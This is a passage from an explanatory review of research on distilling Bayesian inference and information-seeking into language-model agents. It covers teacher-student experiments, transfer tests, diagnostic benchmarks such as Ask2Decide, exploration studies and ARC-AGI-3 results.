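The first term favors beliefs that explain the new answer $y_t$ to question $a_t$, and the second keeps the new belief close to the old one. If $\mathcal Q$ contains the exact Bayesian belief, that belief maximizes the objective. It does for the circuits and words, where the program can list every hypothesis. For films, the belief is only a mean and a spread for each of the eight weights. Suppose the user prefers a film with more action to one with more romance. The exact belief would record that the action weight is probably larger than the romance weight, but the teacher can only raise its estimate of one and lower that of the other.

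### When copying the actions is enough

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of student on each task. One learned to write only the teacher's questions and final answer, while the other also learned to write the teacher's belief before each action, in a block of text called a scratchpad.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding | All 24 outputs right | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
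| Movie Recommendation | Best film recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Word Guess | Average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The untrained model is a weak baseline. In Movie Recommendation, all its questions were invalid because they didn't follow the required format. In Word Guess, it usually failed to use the information it had. Its first three guesses left only one possible word in 80% of games, but it solved only 6% of games that quickly. The trained student got 97% of individual circuits right, compared with a published 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that was tested with different prompts.

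Copying actions was enough for the circuits because most of the final answer is a list of replies the student has already received. In Movie Recommendation, by contrast, the student has to estimate eight weights from ten replies and then score 40 films. By swapping parts of the process, Li and colleagues found that the action-only student asked fairly useful questions but couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. It recommended the best film only 8.5% of the time even when it saw its teacher's questions and answers, while a near-exact Bayesian program using the student's own questions and the answers to them succeeded 30.5% of the time.

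The scratchpad fixed much of this, though not necessarily because it contains a belief. Before recommending a film, the student also writes a score for all 40 candidates, so it can write out a calculation that the action-only student has to do internally. The experiment can't separate these two benefits because it has no student that writes out its work without stating a belief.

The format of the scratchpad matters too. In Word Guess, the student trained on the first version, which listed the remaining words, needed 31.9 attempts on average, no better than the untrained model. Llama reads text in chunks that can hide individual letters ("ENACT" becomes "EN" and "ACT"), so the student couldn't tell which words fitted the feedback. Spelling out every word in the scratchpad and checking it letter by letter reduced the average to 3.1 attempts on the same 100 games.

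The final student failed in nine of 400 games. In seven of them, it mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list and then repeated the same guess until the game ended. The teacher never makes this mistake, so its records contain no examples of recovering from it.

### Which parts of the teacher matter

Li and colleagues then changed one part of the teacher at a time. The table shows how each change affected the student's success rate, in percentage points. For Word Guess, success means finding the word within three attempts.

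| Change to the teacher | Circuit Decoding | Movie Recommendation | Word Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random questions to the most informative ones | +42 | +17 | +21 |
| From the variational belief to an exact or near-exact one | −28 | +6 | 0 |
| From the Bayesian program to Llama-3.1-70B | −92 | −3 | Not tested |

The circuit results and the last row are for action-only students, and the others are for students that wrote their beliefs.

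The choice of questions had the largest consistent effect among the Bayesian teachers, but the film result probably exaggerates it. The random teacher repeated a question on 2% of its turns, while its student repeated one on 80%. At each step the student writes the text it assigns the highest probability. When the teacher's questions follow no pattern, the most probable question hardly changes from turn to turn, so the student asked far worse questions than random ones. The circuit result is more convincing because the random teacher solved only 70% of the puzzles there.

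More exact inference helped where the variational belief was a rough approximation, as with the films. It made no difference in Word Guess, where both teachers made identical guesses. The drop on circuits is surprising. The exact teacher's student asked good questions. In 89 of its 107 failures, the replies had already determined the whole answer, but the student wrote it down wrongly. Writing out beliefs reduced the drop from 28 points to 9. Li and colleagues suspect that the way the exact teacher broke ties between equally good questions made its records harder to predict, but they haven't shown this.

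Chance in training may also have contributed, since each student was trained only once. In Word Guess, two action-only students trained on identical records averaged 19.2 and 15.4 attempts.

The 70B model was a poor teacher because it was bad at the tasks. It solved 0.2% of the training circuits, and its student solved none of the test circuits. A larger model is not automatically a good teacher, but a current reasoning model that could solve the circuits might be.

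### What distillation saves

The students were also slower than the program that taught them. The program takes about 0.25 seconds on an ordinary processor for a set of circuits and 3.3 seconds for a film recommendation. On a graphics processor, the students took 26 seconds, or 120 seconds when they wrote out their beliefs. The program is therefore the better choice when it is available and fits the task. Distillation makes sense if the calculation it replaces takes much more computation, or if the student can use the skill on tasks for which nobody has written a program.

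BED-LLM calls a language model many times before every question. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, moved this computation into training. Amortizing a calculation means doing it once and reusing the result. Their method trains the model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, with one reward for each question's expected information gain and another for finding the answer in few turns.

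The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on Twenty Questions and tested them on categories they had not seen in training. With the paper's settings, BED-LLM considers 15 questions and 15 hypotheses per turn, so it has to estimate how likely each answer is for 225 question-hypothesis pairs. The trained model writes a question without making these estimates. Its games took as long as the untrained model's and were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM's.

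Training more than doubled the 7B model's success rate, but it raised the 14B model's by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so some of the improvement from training may come from learning to guess sooner. The trained 7B model did make specific guesses earlier than the untrained one.

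### Learning from educated guesses

The main claim of *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) is that distillation has the second possible benefit, a skill the student can use on new tasks. The student is a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds it sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the simulated user chose. The user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price are hidden and have 624 possible combinations.

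The teacher, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 equal probability and rules out those that conflict with the user's choices. After five rounds, it predicts the user's choice among new flights 81% of the time. Qiu and colleagues compared it with an "oracle" teacher that knows the preferences and always recommends the right flight. They trained students only on flights, then tested them on flights, hotels and a simulated online shop with real product descriptions. Each cell shows final accuracy for the untrained model, the oracle's student and the Bayesian Assistant's student. Random choice scores 33% on flights and hotels.

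| Student | Flights | Hotels | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

The Bayesian Assistant often recommends the wrong flight in early rounds, yet it was a better teacher than the oracle in every case, probably because its recommendations depend only on information the student also has. Suppose the user's choices so far make it 60% likely that they prefer Flight 1. In such cases, the Bayesian Assistant always recommends Flight 1, while the oracle recommends another flight 40% of the time, based on information the student doesn't have.

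The students also improved over the rounds with 500 human users, although every model was less accurate because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The Bayesian-trained students beat the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that users never choose against their preferences, so one careless choice can make it rule out a user's true preferences.

These students learned to recommend flights by copying recommendations alone, an approach that failed for films in Li and colleagues' experiments. The flight task is easier, with four features and three options. The students also trained on far more recommendations, 31,200 compared with 3,600 for films.

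#### Whether the student holds a belief

A student could copy good recommendations without tracking the user's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues checked the trained Gemma models for this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). The Bayesian-trained model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model.

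Linear probes recovered an estimate of the user's preferences from each model's middle layers, and the Bayesian Assistant's formula gave the best flight for that estimate. Choosing flights this way raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model, so that model was already using nearly all of the preference information the probe could recover. Agreement rose from 69% to 78% for the oracle-trained model, so that model contained preference information it wasn't using.

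To test whether the belief affects the recommendation, Tsvilodub and colleagues overwrote part of the model's internal activity with the pattern for a different preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They scored whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained one 0.52, which is close to chance. The intervention had to cover 33 words or word fragments and eight layers to have an effect, so the belief is spread out in the model. These tests all used flights, so they don't show whether the same belief-tracking operates in the online shop.

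### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

Li and colleagues tested transfer by training students on two of their puzzles and evaluating them on the third. All three puzzles used the same action format so that unfamiliar formatting would not cause failures.

| New task | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding | All 24 outputs right | 0% | 0% | 92% |
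| Circuit Decoding | Queries sufficient to determine the answer | 46% | 5% | 99.7% |
| Movie Recommendation | Best film recommended | 2% | 3% | 35% |
| Word Guess | Average attempts | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

The students had learned their two training tasks well, but almost none of that skill transferred to the held-out task, and on circuits their queries became much worse. In a second experiment, the students only had to rank eight possible queries by information gain. They learned to do this on two tasks and were tested on the third. They never beat both the untrained model and a control trained on shuffled scores, whichever task was held out. On circuits, the student's first choice tended to be an input with many ones, such as 111, which was usually not the most informative query.

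The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups tested different kinds of transfer. In the flight task, the options are random, the user picks one, and the student only has to interpret the choice, so it never decides what information to seek. Moving from flights to hotels and products changes the subject, but the student still infers someone's tastes from their choices and picks from a short list. Moving from films to circuits changes the hidden variable, the kind of evidence and the form of the answer, and the student also has to choose its own questions.

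Some of the transfer to the online shop also doesn't depend on Bayesian teaching. Training on the oracle's answers accounts for 23 of the 26 points gained by Qwen, but only 7 of the 19 gained by Gemma. Practice with the five-round format may have helped in both cases.

Training on more varied tasks might produce a more general skill, but the evidence so far is limited. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write more than 10,000 scenarios, each with a short program that computes the correct distribution for every question about it. For example, a student model might have to estimate a player's strength from the results of a few matches. Students trained only on sports scenarios also made smaller errors on healthcare ones. On the flight task, however, training on these scenarios raised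 Llama 3 8B's accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.3%. The model became less overconfident, and its average log loss fell from 2.91 to 1.25. But assigning each flight a probability of one third would score 1.10, so the improvement in log loss reflects lower confidence more than better inference of preferences.

Unlike those students, the models that Hartmann and colleagues trained asked questions. The team tested them on the medical task MediQ without further training. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model, changes too small to show that the skill carried over. Hartmann and colleagues note that the belief-reward method of Auzina and colleagues did generalize from Twenty Questions to customer service and personalization, so question-asking may still transfer.

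#### An experiment that would decide

The two studies differ both in who chooses the evidence and in how far the new task is from the old one, so they cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| New task | Student only interprets evidence | Student chooses its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, such as flights to hotels | Transfers (Qiu and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Different, such as films to circuits | Not tested | Does not transfer (Li and colleagues) |

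Researchers could fill the upper gap by letting the flight student choose which flights the user compares, training it to imitate a teacher that maximizes information gain, and testing it on hotels. They could fill the lower gap by training a student on films and words with the questions already chosen, then giving it a full set of circuit queries and replies and asking for the 24 outputs. If only the first student succeeds, the obstacle is the distance between tasks, and if only the second succeeds, it is choosing questions.

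Both tests should use the same base model and several training runs. They also need a control student trained on the same dialogues but with the teacher's recommendations or answers shuffled, so that the control student learns the format without learning to infer anything. If distance is the obstacle, the next step would be to spread a fixed number of training episodes over 2, 10 and 50 kinds of task. Li and colleagues used only two, which may be too few for a model to learn what the tasks have in common.

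## Testing whether an agent seeks and uses information

An agent that fails on a new task may have asked useless questions or misread good answers, and its success rate can be the same either way. An agent can fail for four reasons: it misunderstands the task, it chooses poor observations, it updates its belief badly, or it doesn't act on a correct belief. Each problem needs a different fix. For example, training an agent to ask better questions won't help much if it ignores the answers.

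### Finding the fault

In one version of the CSV task, the agent may print the first line once without penalty, and then gets a single attempt to load the file. An agent that loads with commas without looking succeeds 67% of the time, while one that prints the line and loads with the delimiter it suggests succeeds 90%. If a tested agent succeeds 67% of the time, its builder can look for the reason by changing the test and running it again.

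| Fault | Change to the test | Result that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of the task | Supply all the facts: the delimiter and what "largest order" means | The agent still fails often |
| Poor choice of observations | Fix the questions: the harness prints the first line in every run | Success rises to about 90% |
| Poor updating | Supply the oracle's belief: the harness also gives the correct probabilities | Success rises only after this change |
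| Poor use of a correct belief | Blank the answers: the harness replaces the line with "unavailable" | The agent's stated probabilities change, but its choice of delimiter doesn't |

The last comparison needs runs in which the line suggests a semicolon or a tab, because a line that suggests a comma only confirms the agent's first guess. Supplying the oracle's belief can reveal the same fault. If the agent has the correct probabilities in its prompt and success stays at 67%, it isn't acting on them. Qwen3-8B failed to act on the probabilities it was given in Ding and colleagues' box game when its reasoning was turned off.

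The version of the test that supplies all the facts should come first, because an agent that can't write the loading code will fail every other version too. An agent with a wrong model can still pass this version. For example, an agent that thinks headings never contain commas will pass because it doesn't have to interpret a heading, and its mistake will show up in later versions as poor updating.

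The builder should also keep each fix in place while adding the next, instead of trying each one alone, because one fault can hide the benefit of fixing another. If an agent is weak at both asking questions and interpreting the answers, like the one in the self-locking example, fixing one of these weaknesses improves it only slightly, so neither fix looks important by itself.

Blanking the answers requires no oracle, so it can be used on tasks where nobody can compute the correct belief. But if the agent chose the questions, a small drop in success could mean either that it ignored the answers or that its questions were useless. The "Unknown" test by Zou and colleagues has this ambiguity because its agents chose their own questions. Blanking the answers to questions that the builder knows to be useful is safer.

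With about 50 runs of each version, a statistical test will detect a rise from 67% to 90% roughly four times out of five. Smaller differences need many more runs.

### Planning with facts missing

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark that compares agents with and without all the facts. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a request and some records, and it can call an optimization program. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, knows several facts that the records leave out, such as that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The episode ends after at most 15 operator messages and two revisions.

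A solver calculates how much each hidden fact matters. The loss $\ell$ of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. If $\theta$ is the problem without the hidden fact and $\theta'$ is the problem with it, the regret of not knowing the fact is

$$\Delta=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\,\ell(x;\theta')\}$$

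A fact's regret is the loss that even the safest plan $x$ might incur if the agent doesn't know that fact. For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353. Most tasks pair such facts with "twins", which sound just as important but have a regret of zero. For example, Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not that deadline exists.

A fact can affect the result without being useful to the planner. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so not knowing the price causes zero regret. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides causes no regret for an agent that knows only the records, but causes a regret of 0.141 for one that knows everything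 else.

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. The loss columns describe each model's first plan, and the last two columns give the share of facts the operator had disclosed before that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss | Loss with all facts | Useful facts found | Twins found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
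| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the prompt contained all the facts, only 5–28% of first plans were infeasible. GPT-6.1 Sol understood most of the tasks and could solve them, so its problem is how it gets or uses information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the same problem and also plans poorly. Even with every fact in the prompt, its loss was 0.59 on the 17 large tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best.

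Ask2Decide doesn't fully separate poor questions from poor use of the answers, because no model received a fixed set of good questions. But missed facts could account for most of the failures. A task has about three useful facts on average, and an agent that independently found each one with probability 0.52 would find all three only 14% of the time.

The preference for useful facts over twins is weak. The three models that asked regularly found useful facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, but with one run per task, the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. The preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and found 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

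However, the comparison is harsher than it looks, because the solver usually computes a twin's regret from the actual answer, which the agent can't know before it asks. If vehicle 2 had been due back at 9:00 instead of 10:40, the question might have changed the plan. A question's value of information averages over all the answers the agent thinks possible, so asking about a twin can be sensible. An ideal agent would therefore find some twins too, and Tang and colleagues don't report how many. As a future baseline, they suggest an agent that chooses questions by regret, which would help settle this.

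They also found that scores after revisions hide poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The other three models started at 0.60 to 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. A rejection signals that something is missing, so only the first plan shows whether the agent would have discovered that by itself.

### People and simulated users

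Most tests of this kind use a language model as the user. To check how realistic that is, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They compared the people's 321 replies with those of a model given only the facts and the rules for answering.

People and the simulated user differed most after a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, often saying only that it was wrong. The simulated user left it out in 7%. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters against the simulated user's 35.

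A cooperative simulator can repair an agent's plan even if the agent doesn't ask a good question. With the simulated user, the agent's first plans were infeasible more often than with people (48.5% against 32.9%), but its final plans slightly less often (6.1% against 7.6%). The difference in final plans is too small to mean much, but the simulator clearly changes how an agent recovers from an infeasible first plan.

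Tang and colleagues then built a second simulator that samples its behavior from rates measured in people. It withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan, much closer to the human rate. The results for the four models come from this simulator. A scripted program that asked it about every hidden fact in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. In the other task, the simulator mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend.

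Even the human sessions were somewhat artificial. The participants were not experts in routing or rostering. They read the facts from notes, saw an automatic check of each plan, and followed instructions to answer only specific questions. A real dispatcher might volunteer the 10:00 deadline or forget to mention it.

### Exploring without a task

In May 2026, Ye, Shi and colleagues (*Look Before You Leap*) put agents into three text environments for up to 100 steps, with no task except to learn as much as they could. They measured exploration checkpoint coverage, which is how many items the agent discovered from a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions.

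To test whether the discoveries were useful, they gave each explorer's notes to the same agent, an untrained Qwen3-4B, and had it attempt ordinary tasks. Because this second agent is the same for every explorer, any difference in its success comes from what the explorers found and wrote down. The table shows averages over the three environments, with the change in the second agent's success in percentage points.

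| Explorer | Coverage | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded task completion made both small models explore less. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 63 steps on average before training and 7 afterward. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity, since the models were trained with a goal and tested without one. But narrow behavior also appeared when there was a goal. In failed runs, 63.4% of a task-trained agent's actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error.

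Adding one exploration run for every five task runs during training cut the repeats to 24.9% and raised recovery to 20.1%. For Qwen3-4B, average task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2% without a separate exploration phase, and to 79.5% with one. The agent trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first.

Coverage measures whether an agent can explore, not whether it knows when exploring is worthwhile. Every item on the list counts the same, and the agent isn't penalized for using its 100 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent whose task was to find a mug would leave most of the list unchecked. Brief exploration can also do harm, as it did on ALFWorld, where notes from explorers limited to ten steps lowered the second agent's success, even when the explorer had been trained to explore.

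### Committing too early

An agent that delegates work has to find out which other agents are reliable. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents do this, using a bandit problem. An agent handed out 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, choosing one of two peers for each. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent didn't know these rates.

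Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. Over 30 runs, the number of questions sent to the better peer clustered near 0 and near 50. The UCB rule, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options, sent most questions to the better peer. Krishnamurthy and co-authors reported similarly weak exploration by single agents in bandits in 2024.

The prompt in each round listed how often the agent had tried each peer and how well that peer had done, which is all a Bayesian agent needs from the history. Poor record-keeping therefore can't explain the early commitment. The remaining explanations are how the models interpreted the counts or how they chose what to try next.

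It is less clear how much the habit lowers the models' scores. An agent that stays with the worse peer for all 50 rounds gets five fewer correct answers, on average, than one that stays with the better peer. An agent that picks a peer at random and never switches averages 27.5 correct answers, the same as if it alternated throughout. Even the Bayes-optimal agent would sometimes end up with the worse peer, because 50 rounds are too few to identify the better one reliably. Telling 60% from 50% with confidence takes almost 400 tries of each. A program can calculate the optimal policy for a game this small, and comparing the models' total successes with that policy's would show how far they fall short.

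In larger experiments, agents worked on shared problems and revised their answers after consulting one another. Prompting them to balance exploring with using what they knew when picking peers often worked worse than choosing peers at random. Choi and colleagues improved performance substantially, at least in this setting, by having the harness rather than the agents choose each peer, using an estimate of how helpful each one would be plus a bonus for uncertainty.

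### Learning the rules of a game

Despite these failures, scores have risen quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come with no instructions. The agent has to learn the controls and the goal by acting. Its score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline, so aimless exploration lowers the score.

Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026) reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. The next generation did no better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, scores were much higher.

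| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The July scores come from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores appear in two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* for GPT-6.2 Astra and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* for Fable 5.2.

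These agents explore efficiently by ordinary standards. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Both setups use the same model but differ in what it retains between calls. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. With GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort set to "none", this change alone raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the apparent inability to learn the games therefore came from losing information between calls, which also hurt agents that stored their beliefs only in a written summary.

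### Why a high score doesn't reveal a belief

These games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, as ARC Prize points out. An agent can therefore score 100% on them without computing any probabilities. If it presses a button and sees a door open, it has learned what that button does in that situation, and one failed press can permanently rule out a hypothesis.

Suppose one of four buttons opens a door. An agent that tries each button once and crosses off the failures will always find the right one. Now suppose the right button works only 70% of the time. After one failed press, the probability that the pressed button is the right one should fall from 0.25 to 0.09, so the agent should try the others and then come back to it. An agent that crosses off each failed button permanently will fail to open the door in 30% of games. An agent that returns to failed buttons will get the same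 score as this one in the deterministic game but a very different score in the noisy game, so adding noise to ARC-style games would be a simple way to distinguish them.

The successful agents' records look more like lists of facts than probability distributions. ARC Prize quotes notes from GPT-6 Astra that give positions, lengths and planned moves in the model's own shorthand, with no probabilities. When it could run programs, the model wrote a simulator and planner for each game and checked its predictions against what it saw. Another system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with the open-source model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents test their guesses with short batches of actions and save confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files. When one observation can settle a question,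 such records are close to what exact Bayesian updating would give.

None of this rules out that the models track probabilities internally. The psychologist Gary Marcus welcomed the symbolic models, but he complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that little is known about how the system works, and he called its robustness the key question. Scores can't answer that question; it would take tests that change the evidence and check whether the agent's probabilities and choices change by the right amount.

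The games also differ from Ask2Decide in how the agent learns that something is missing. A move that does nothing shows the agent that it has a rule wrong, but there is no sign of a dispatcher's unstated deadline until the plan fails. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues didn't test either Astra model or Fable 5.2, so their results can't show whether skill at discovering a game's rules carries over to questioning a person.
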